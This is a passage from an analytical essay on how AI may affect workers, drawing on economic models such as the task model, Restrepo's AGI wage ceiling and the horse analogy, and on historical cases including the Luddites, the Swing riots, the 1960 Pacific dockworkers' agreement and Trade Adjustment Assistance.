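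Esposito and Zhang simulate a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency. If it arrives all at once, total hours of paid work fall by 4.6% and real wages by 9.2%, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only 0.23% and wages by 0.1%, because old firms shed work gradually enough for new products to absorb it. Whether hours end up higher or lower than before depends mostly on how much of their extra income people take as leisure.

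Official statistics could make a small dip look worse, because new work often begins with founders or freelancers, whom payroll counts leave out. If that work takes one to three years to show up, a true dip of 0.23% would appear as 0.6% to 1%, and the recovery, which comes after about seven years in the simulation, could seem to take nearly twelve.

The simulation supports one part of the adoption framing, that slow spread reduces the harm to workers as a group. It gives much less evidence on whether incumbents lose, because a single household that shares everything supplies all the labour in the model. If a support agent aged 55 loses her job and a new firm hires a 25-year-old, the household is no worse off. A 50% improvement over seven years is also small compared with how quickly AI has become cheaper. Both authors work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems,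 so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work.

### Whether slow spread protects workers

In a trade of 1,000 workers spread evenly over forty-year careers, 25 retire each year, the same 2.5% used in the bootmaking calculation. If employers stop hiring, 250 workers will have retired after ten years. For the trade to halve in that time, another 250 must leave in mid-career, a third of the 750 who have not reached retirement age.

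| Time in which the trade halves | Workers who retire | Workers pushed out in mid-career |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 125 | 375 |
| 10 years | 250 | 250 |
| 20 years | 500 | None |
| 40 years | 1,000 | None, and employers hire 500 new workers |

In this example, nobody has to leave early if the technology takes at least twenty years to spread. The claim that slow spread protects workers is correct in that case, though no young person can enter the trade for twenty years. The protection disappears quickly as the time falls below twenty years.

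Employment in American farming fell faster than retirement alone could explain. It dropped by 29% in the 1950s and 36% in the 1960s, when retirement could have removed only about a quarter of workers in each decade. Tractors had been spreading for forty years by then, so their slow early adoption did not prevent a rapid decline in employment later. Many people left farms willingly for better pay.

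The number of bank tellers fell by about 36% between 2010 and 2023, close to the 32% fall that retirement alone would have produced. Tellers also tend to leave for other jobs long before retirement, so banks could probably have made most of these cuts by not filling vacancies. In general, a trade can shrink quickly without many dismissals only if people leave it often, rather than train for it and stay.

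A technology that spreads slowly across a country can still arrive suddenly in one place. Dial telephones took more than half a century to replace manual switchboards across the United States, but the operators in each city lost their work overnight. AI could spread unevenly too, with one large employer automating a whole department while most firms have barely started.

The example has so far assumed that people who stay in the trade keep their pay, but wages can fall long before jobs disappear. If workers earn 100 and a machine can do the work at the cost of a worker earning 70, customers can use that lower price to bargain, even where few firms have bought the machine. Young people may also keep entering a trade that is about to decline. Handloom weavers' pay more than halved while their numbers were still growing, although the power loom was not the main reason for the fall in pay.

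If the 1,000 workers all take a pay cut from 100 to 70 at the start, and their trade then shrinks so slowly that nobody has to leave, each loses about 600 over an average of twenty remaining working years, or 600,000 together. If instead pay holds at 100 but the trade halves in ten years, 250 workers are pushed out with an average of about twenty working years left. If each earns half as much afterwards, they lose 1,000 each, or 250,000 together. The slow decline costs the workers more than twice as much in total, although the fast one is far harder on the people it pushes out. A count of jobs would show no dismissals in the slow case.

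## Economic models and the example of the horse

No machine has ever done nearly everything that employers pay people to do. Economists studying AI that could do so use models, and some use the example of the horse.

### Tasks on a line

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a range of tasks that either people or machines can do. For a shirt, for example, the tasks include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result. They place the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the upper end. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. A new machine moves I up the line. New work for people moves N up, and the lower end moves up with it, so an old task done by machines drops out.

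In the simplest version, customers spend the same amount on every stretch of the line, so workers' share of income equals the length of their stretch:

labour share = N − I

Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4. People do the tasks between 9.4 and 10, and the labour share is 60%. If automation moves I to 9.5, the share falls to 50%. If people then start doing new tasks and N rises to 10.1, the share returns to 60%. In the full model the share also depends on how expensive workers are relative to machines, but Acemoglu and Restrepo think this effect is small.

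Total pay is output multiplied by the labour share, so it falls when automation shrinks the share by more than it raises output. If an economy produces 100 and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, output has to reach 120 to keep total pay at 60. With a fixed stock of machinery, output rises that much only if the machines do their new tasks for about a sixth of what the workers cost. If they do them for 60% of the cost, output rises only to about 105, and total pay falls to about 52.5. More investment can make up the difference later, much as Allen thinks it did after Engels' pause.

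Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little money, such as automated customer service, "so-so technologies". In their view, these can hurt workers more than machines that save a lot. Automation is also more dangerous for workers where wages are low, because replacing each worker saves less.

American farming shows the model working out well. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved to industry, which used more labour, and industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. The figures since the Second World War are less encouraging:

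| United States, change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Effect of displacement on demand for labour | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of reinstatement on demand for labour | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total wages per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share that the prices of labour and machinery could not explain. They assumed competitive markets, so if a union lost power, or a company gained enough power to raise its prices, the result would look like displacement. The table is therefore good evidence that conditions worsened for workers after 1987, but weaker evidence that machines were the cause.

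Nothing in the model ensures that N grows as fast as I, and if the two became equal, the labour share in the simple formula would be zero.

### Why horses survived canals and railways

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers with horses in several articles around 1980. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle and so made workers' minds more valuable, because somebody had to guide the machines. Computers replace mental work as well, so he expected the market forces that had raised wages to start lowering them. He thought wage cuts would only delay the replacement of workers, as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors.

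In *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, Tim H, an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong, asks why earlier machines had not replaced horses. A horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so when England's canal age began around 1750, some people expected the country to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew.

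Railways destroyed the stagecoach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, where twenty-nine coaches ran each day in early 1830 and only one in 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Economists usually give the same two reasons for expecting people to keep their jobs: cheaper output sells in larger quantities, and new tasks appear.

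Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015) that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840. By 1960 it had three million. Engines could pull ploughs, wagons, coaches and guns, so horses replaced in one kind of work had hardly any other work to do.

Early on, it was not obvious that tractors would replace farm horses. A tractor seller's booklet of 1915 assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Manufacturers kept improving the machines until they could do the light jobs too. Similarly, what AI cannot do today is weak evidence of what it will be unable to do later.

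Leontief's forecast for people has not come true. When he published an article on it in *Scientific American* in September 1982, American unemployment was above 10%, and he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next. The blog Conversable Economist (2016) points out that unemployment later fell to 5.5% or less for several long periods, and that Leontief wrote very little about new industries. It gives him more credit for expecting inequality to rise. His failed forecast is only weak evidence against the comparison with horses. People had wrongly predicted the end of the horse for generations, and we would expect a long run of false alarms whether a general substitute eventually arrives or never does.

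### Comparative advantage

Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to think that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity, and conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks. The first claim is true by definition. An absolute advantage means doing a task better, and a comparative advantage means giving up less of something else to do it, so nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything. But this was also true of horses, as Cowen (2012) recognized in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?*, which asks where exactly the theory breaks down.

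Tim H answers with an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre it ploughs means 10 fewer ton-miles hauled, compared with 5 for the horse. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer has a horse, a tractor, three acres to plough, and customers who will pay for any hauling. Without the horse, the tractor spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest of the day. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor finishes ploughing sooner and hauls 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer a dollar a day, and it is worth keeping as long as its daily upkeep is less than that, say 80 cents.

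Now suppose tractors become common and the price of hauling drops to 5 cents. The horse is as strong as ever and still has its comparative advantage, but it earns 50 cents and costs 80 cents to keep, so the farmer sells it. Comparative advantage determines the horse's best job, but not whether that job covers its upkeep. For people, the equivalent of upkeep is the wage they need to live on, or the wage below which they would rather not work.

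Horses were still replaced even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. In the comments under the essay, Tim H concedes that this is awkward, since tractors lowered one of the horse's main costs, but he concludes that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, probably mattered more. AI might lower a much wider range of people's costs. Equitable Growth's hope for the typical worker depends on goods losing value faster than labour does. Housing is an obvious difficulty because it needs land.

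Workers also need equipment, and Tim H sketches a model in which investors choose between equipping a worker and buying a machine that works alone. Wages hold steady only if technology that helps workers improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If the replacing kind improves by 10% a year, the helping kind has to improve by 3.3%. If it improves by only 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year, because investors put a growing share of their money into machines that work alone. The one-third figure comes from a conventional assumption about the role of capital. The model probably exaggerates the danger because it includes no new tasks.

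### How people differ from horses

Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He joked in 1983 that horses with votes could have got Congress to put 20 million of them out to pasture and charge it to the military budget. The vote is probably the most important difference. Most workers in rich countries today have it, unlike British weavers.

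People can also own the machines. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family that, fifty years earlier, had worked 75 or 80 hours a week and lived mostly on what amounted to wages. By 1982 it worked far less, and although its wage income might have fallen, it lived much better on the return from its machinery. Conversable Economist objects that about 90% of the family's neighbours had left farming over those fifty years. Most of those who left did not own such equipment. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* concludes that the effect of robots on workers depends mainly on who owns them. Shares in AI companies and data centres belong mostly to people who are already rich, so ownership protects few of the workers who would need protection.

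Businesses could replace all their workers and still have customers, although some people doubt this because workers are customers too. Income from machines goes to the machines' owners, who can spend it on other things or invest it in more machines. Sales might slump during the change, but an economy can keep going on the spending of a small group. The replaced workers would still need money from another source. Leontief worried about lost purchasing power, and imagined a paradise in which machines made everything and people starved because nobody paid them wages.

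Customers sometimes want to deal with a human being. In an extract that DeLong (2015) posted in *Must-Read*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that human contact is central to many transactions. Horses kept a few jobs where customers wanted the animal itself, such as racing and pony rides. People would keep many more jobs of this kind, including much of live entertainment and some of care, though it is hard to believe that these could employ everyone at good wages.

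People can also take some of the gains from machines as time off. Leontief noted that the American working week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then hardly changed for thirty years. According to figures Mokyr and colleagues cite, yearly hours per worker in the richest economies halved between 1870 and 1998. So industrial countries avoided mass unemployment partly by reducing working hours, but that reduction has slowed a good deal in the United States.

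### Wages if AI could do every job

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, places Leontief's worry in a longer history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, so population growth left more workers sharing the same fields and kept wages low. Manufacturers then learned to build more and more machines, but they could not add workers in the same way, so each worker became more valuable. Korinek thinks AI could reverse this effect, because if a company can copy a system that does what a worker does, labour becomes as easy to multiply as machinery.

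In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the model, machines take on increasingly complex tasks. If enough work always remains that is too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human work has a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

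Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, gives a less gloomy account. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls some work, such as producing energy, a bottleneck, because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or literature, is supplementary, and can stay the same size while everything else grows. The economy eventually automates every bottleneck, since leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because AI in this model is like a huge country trading with a tiny one, where the huge country may make both goods and set their prices.

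Wages then depend on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If AI needs $20,000 of computing power to do a bookkeeper's work for a year, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than that. A bookkeeper who accepts $20,000 still gets hired, because that frees the computing power for other work. In the model, computing power always has other uses, so its price never falls to zero and neither do wages. But wages stop growing while output continues to grow, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

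How soon this would happen depends on how much computing power the work takes. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 calculations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the world's billions of workers. But an AI system does not have to imitate a whole brain to do accounting, so the estimates are little help in predicting when any particular wage would reach its ceiling.

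Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, its members would earn their old wages. If they were earning less in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy someone would already have arranged it.

This covers only the total, so some workers could still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the zone has to compete with AI companies for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and land rents together would still rise, but a worker who rents could still be worse off. Horses could not bid for land. The Amish, who still farm with horses, run something like a zone without tractors, and it lasts because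 they own farms and want to keep it.

The path to AGI matters more to current workers than the final level of wages. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects automation to be gradual and total wages to rise as it proceeds. If computing power is plentiful and each advance depends on a new discovery, companies automate each task as soon as they can. People whose work AI cannot yet do may then earn a large wage premium, but lose it suddenly when AI takes over the last task that suits their skills. Handloom weavers earned such a premium in their best years.

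In April, Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that much of today's work may never be important enough to automate. The argument offers workers only limited reassurance. In the model, companies leave such work to people because people do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste computing power. If pay rose far enough, the companies would replace them.

David Autor, who led the research on new job titles, is more hopeful about pay. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he argued that rich countries are short of workers because their populations are ageing, and that AI could help people without elite training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers. Nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, already do part of a doctor's job. He thinks pay depends on useful, scarce expertise, and that a tool that adds to a worker's judgement can make that worker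 more valuable. He presented this as a possible result of good choices, not a forecast.

Autor and Korinek disagree mainly about whether AI will continue to need people. Autor's account holds if a nurse with an AI system makes better decisions than the system alone. If the system does as well without her, it adds to the supply of expertise and her pay falls. In that case, a shortage of young workers would not help her much, because companies could fill the gap with more copies of the system.

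### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how general a substitute AI is becoming. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and measured how often judges found the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

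The rise from 2.5% to 41% took only thirteen months. The projects come from many trades, so a system could not reach 41% by being good at just one. In this respect AI looks more like the engine than the power loom.

An AI agent can be worth using even if it usually fails. Suppose a client has 100 projects that freelancers would do for $200 each. The client tries the agent on every project, spends $30 checking each attempt, and hires freelancers for the failures. Ignoring the cost of the AI itself, the agent saves money if it succeeds on more than 15% of the projects. At a 2.5% success rate, the client spends $3,000 on checking and $19,500 on freelancers, or $22,500 in total, compared with $20,000 for freelancers alone. At 41.3%, the total is about $14,700. The client saves roughly a quarter and freelancers lose 41% of the work, which is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by a so-so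 technology.

The index leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on dealing with people in person, so it provides little evidence about electricians or nurses. Freelance projects come with a written brief, whereas many employees spend much of their time working out what needs doing. The index does not measure pay, employment, or whether clients would order more videos or building designs if they became cheaper. In the task model, it measures how far I has moved along a fixed set of tasks. An agent could score 100% while people still earned a living from new kinds of work that no client had thought of ordering in 2025.

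## Protest, bargaining and compensation for workers who lost

Economists often judge a change by whether the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, as the 9,000 gainers in the worked example could. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. A change can pass it even if nobody pays the losers anything. Workers who lost out to machines have had to win compensation by protesting, bargaining with employers or persuading governments to pay.

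### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They signed letters "General Ludd", after an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. Their demands differed by trade. Framework knitters around Nottingham, who made stockings, wanted employers to pay the agreed rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop selling cheap stockings cut from wide sheets of knitted cloth. They did not object to the hand-worked knitting frame itself, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted mill owners to remove the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire, where handloom weavers' pay was collapsing, crowds attacked power looms.

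Luddite bands often sent an employer their demands first and attacked only if he refused. Most bands had fewer than a dozen members. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, while as many as a million people worked in textiles. The Luddites were mostly skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and whose trades had once had some legal protection.

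The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north. In 1812 Parliament raised the penalty for frame-breaking from transportation overseas to death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech to the House of Lords, saying that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven the frame-breakers to it. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

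The Luddite protests won some gains. E. P. Thompson thought most Nottingham employers had agreed to pay better rates by February 1812. A bill to regulate the knitting trade also passed the Commons, but the Lords rejected it. The gains did not last, and by the early 1830s the cotton trade had about forty times as many power looms as in the Luddites' day.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

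English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter beating grain out of its husks with hand flails, and this work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines. By 1832 the unrest had spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. People called the unrest the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the name signed on many of the threatening letters sent at the time.

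Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning one, mostly for farms to let or for sale, and added the machines listed in official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

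Comparing unrest in parishes with and without threshing machines could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or machines may have spread in places that would have rioted anyway. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their politics. Before 1830, heavy-soil and light-soil parishes had similar levels of unrest. In 1830–32, parishes entirely on heavy soil had less than half as many riots as those with no heavy soil.

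This is good evidence that the machines contributed to the riots, but the estimated size of the effect is hard to believe. The soil method gives an estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 riots caused by each additional recorded machine, against about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. If the higher estimate held everywhere, the roughly 600 recorded machines would have caused about 3,900 riots, more than the parishes had in total. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap between the two estimates to missing records. Labourers attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. Part of the link is also automatic, because rioters could break machines only in parishes that had them, and they attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone.

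Whether labourers could find other work also seems to have mattered. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they do not use the soil method, but they fit the American switch to dial telephones, after which young women did worst in cities where other employers were not hiring.

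The Economist plays down the connection between machines and unrest. Its May 2026 article says, without giving a source, that England had fewer riots in the early nineteenth century, when pay was stagnating, than in later decades of rising real wages. That may be true, although later riots were also more likely to be recorded, because there were more newspapers and, after 1829, professional police. But the claim compares national riot counts between decades of stagnant and rising pay, so it cannot contradict Caprettini and Voth, who compared parishes over the same two years, when politics and food prices were much the same across the country. The Economist also credits the Chartists, a working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s, with winning the vote, but Parliament rejected all three of their major petitions.

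Soldiers put down the Swing riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though only 19 were carried out. The riots may have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, but not to farm labourers. Two years later Parliament made parish relief harsher, so labourers who had lost their winter work got less help than before.

### The Pacific docks

Dockworkers on the American Pacific coast got a much better deal in 1960. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up work rules that limited the pace of loading. Many sling loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Employers had to put eight men in each hold, so four often worked while four rested. When cargo arrived on a pallet, dockworkers had to move it to another pallet before loading it.

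Employers wanted to drop these rules and bring in machines. In October 1960 they signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which let them change work methods and use labour-saving equipment. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the workers. Including $1.5 million they had already promised, the total came to $29 million.

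The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the benefits. If fully registered men in a port worked fewer than 140 hours on average over four weeks because of machinery, the fund would pay them about $2.86 for each hour below 140, less some other income. It would pay nothing if hours fell because trade was bad. Men with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retirement, about a year and a half of basic pay at 35 hours a week. Employers also agreed not to lay off anyone because of automation, so the workforce would shrink as older men retired.

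Carlsson's critical local history, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, puts the industry's savings over the contract at about $200 million. By that estimate, the fund gave workers roughly 15% of the savings. Their basic hourly pay also rose 20% between June 1960 and June 1965, though the union might have won some of that increase without the agreement.

The pay guarantee never faced a serious test because shipments for the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. The fund still held $13 million when the contract ended in 1966, and the union used most of it to pay bonuses of $1,200 each to 10,000 full-time men. Only about $11 million of the original fund was for the guarantee. If machines had halved the hours of 10,000 men, each could have claimed about $2,600 a year, and the money would have run out in about five months. Under the agreement, benefits would then have shrunk to fit the fund.

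The union got these terms largely because employers would save a great deal without the work rules, and the ILWU could close most ports on the coast if employers tried to abolish the rules by force. One association bargained for all the main employers, so no firm had to worry that its rivals would escape the cost. The timing also helped, because containers had taken little of the work by 1960. Carlsson says that union leaders expected to lose if they waited for a showdown.

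Not all dockworkers shared in the deal. Below the fully registered "A men" were the "B men", regular workers who got the jobs left over by the A men, and below them were casual workers whom employers hired by the day. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) describes how B men in San Francisco paid union dues but could not vote, and had to sit in a separate part of the balcony at meetings.

| Group | Benefits from the 1960 agreement |
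|---|---|
| A men with 25 years' service | $7,920 on retirement, pay guarantee, no layoffs |
| Other A men registered by 1960 | Pay guarantee, no layoffs, death and disability benefits |
| Men who became A men after 1960 | No share of the fund, by Weir's account, until the 1966 bonuses |
| B men and casual workers | No share of the fund |

Weir was a critic with a personal stake, as one of 82 B men whom the union and employers expelled from the docks in 1963 after secret hearings. But the text of the agreement supports his main point, because it limits the fund to "present fully registered" men. More than 80% of the expelled men were Black. *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that Black workers filled a disproportionate share of B jobs. The men's legal fight against the union and employers lasted seventeen years, according to Lim, a historian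 who studies the men.

Some A men also objected. More than a third voted against the 1960 agreement. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. According to a union bulletin cited by Weir, the accident rate rose 20% in the first year.

By 1971 containers had cut the work sharply, and about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike for a total of 134 days. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, they won a weekly guarantee of 36 hours' pay for A men and 18 for B men. The next contract, in 1973, covered 13,000 workers, down from about 17,000 in 1962. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in a 1979 book quoted by Air Freight News that membership had declined but "no one has been laid off" and earnings had risen.

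Fairley's verdict is reasonable for the A men, but it leaves out the expelled B men and everyone who would have found work on the docks if the old methods had continued. The union has kept making the same kind of trade. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, it accepted automated terminals from 2008 in return for more benefits. The association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) gives average earnings of $225,848 a year for fully registered longshoremen with at least 2,000 paid hours. The employers publish such figures partly to influence public opinion, but the figures suggest that the remaining jobs are very good.

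### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Most displaced workers have no union that can shut down a whole coast's ports. In 1962 the United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and later also because their employers moved production abroad. It paid for retraining and for extra unemployment benefit during the course. A worker replaced by a machine did not qualify unless foreign trade was also to blame. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), the programme was meant partly to reduce political pressure for tariffs.

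*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimated the programme's effect by comparing workers whose applications went to strict and lenient Department of Labor investigators. As an invented example, suppose strict investigators approve 50% of workers and lenient ones 70%, and workers whose cases go to lenient investigators later earn $2,000 more on average. The 20 extra approvals per hundred workers account for the whole difference, so approval is worth an average of $10,000 to those 20 workers. The method works if chance decides which investigator gets a case.

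Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those whose applications succeeded gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suspects that the courses, mostly short vocational ones, taught skills that soon went out of date. In the regions with the highest unemployment, the programme made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry.

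Training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and the extra unemployment benefit cost about $15,000 a year. Comparing the higher earnings with these costs, Hyman estimates a yearly return of between zero and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) had reached a much gloomier result for the Department of Labor in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*. They compared participants with similar people who drew ordinary unemployment benefit, and found little effect on work or training. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this evaluation and three earlier ones as grounds for closing the programme. But the 2012 evaluation covered only the four years after job losses in 2005 and 2006, so many participants finished training during the Great Recession. People who choose to retrain may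 also differ from those who don't in ways the data don't capture. Hyman's method deals better with both problems, though his study covers only 24 states and the District of Columbia, and mostly stand-alone factories.

Schochet and colleagues estimate that only 25% to 45% of workers offered Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) used it. Some may not have known that they qualified, because the government approved whole plants at a time. For others, especially those near retirement, two years of training was a large commitment. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song found that workers hurt by Chinese imports turned to disability benefits far more than to TAA. Congress let the government's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

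Under one part of the programme, workers aged 50 or older could skip training, take a lower-paid job, and receive up to half the difference in pay for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog. Someone who went from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one could get up to $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who could claim the subsidy found work sooner and earned more in total over the long run. The subsidy paid for itself, even on cautious assumptions. This is encouraging because most losses in the studies of displaced workers came from time out of work or from lower pay in the next job, and the subsidy addresses both.

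### The technology trap

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that workers who lose from a technology can stop it if they are not compensated. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers, because they feared unrest and had little to gain. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the stocking frame because she worried about hand knitters. By 1811, Nottingham knitters worked on that same frame. Frey thinks Britain stopped blocking machines when its government came to depend on trade and manufacturing, and so sent soldiers against the machine-breakers. Twentieth-century workers mostly accepted machines because they expected to share in the gains. If workers today lose and nobody compensates them, they can vote for governments that will restrict the technology.

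Transformer's article argues that the AI backlash will probably end as the Luddites' did, "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". Buyers of cheaper cloth far outnumbered displaced textile workers, and people who pay for legal advice far outnumber junior lawyers. The article says hardly any union or guild has blocked a technology entirely in the long run. But it acknowledges that AI threatens professionals, who make up a larger share of the population than the Luddites did and have much more influence over politics and the media.

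The Luddites' defeat is weak evidence against Frey, since he attributes it to the state taking the employers' side. The threshing riots are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article omits that finding, so the finding deserves less weight, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé had also concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The Pacific docks are clearer evidence that workers can delay a technology, because the union's rules held up labour-saving methods for more than twenty years. Few workers can stop a technology permanently, but delaying it may be enough to win compensation.

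The docks are a counterexample to Mokyr's view that little can be done for the losers beyond retraining them. Employers paid the A men about 15% of what the new methods saved, laid off none of them, and still kept most of the gain. In that case, loss of income could be avoided at modest cost. But the agreement moved some of the loss onto B men and future jobseekers, and it came during a shipping boom. Hardly any of the Luddites or the threshers could vote. The Luddites could not legally form unions, and although Parliament lifted that ban in 1824, farm labourers were in too weak a position to gain much from it. Both groups' losses therefore reflect their lack of power more than any unavoidable effect of machines. Voth draws a similar lesson from the riots, telling the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs.

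Compensation is harder to arrange when the workers who lose out are spread across many employers. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending TAA to people who lose jobs to technology, with the Department of Labor keeping a list of affected occupations. This list would have been easy to write for telephone operators but would be much harder for AI, which may take over part of the work in hundreds of occupations. Employers could then hire fewer people without any worker being able to show that a machine took their job.

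## What employment data show about AI so far

Employment records from the more than three and a half years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show little sign of widespread job losses. Economists disagree about whether AI explains why young people have found it harder to get certain office jobs.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations whose work it can do would be shrinking as a share of all jobs. Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for this in American data, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* summarises their findings. The researchers measured how much the shares of workers in different occupations changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and compared this with similar periods after the commercial computer and internet eras began, in 1984 and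 1996.

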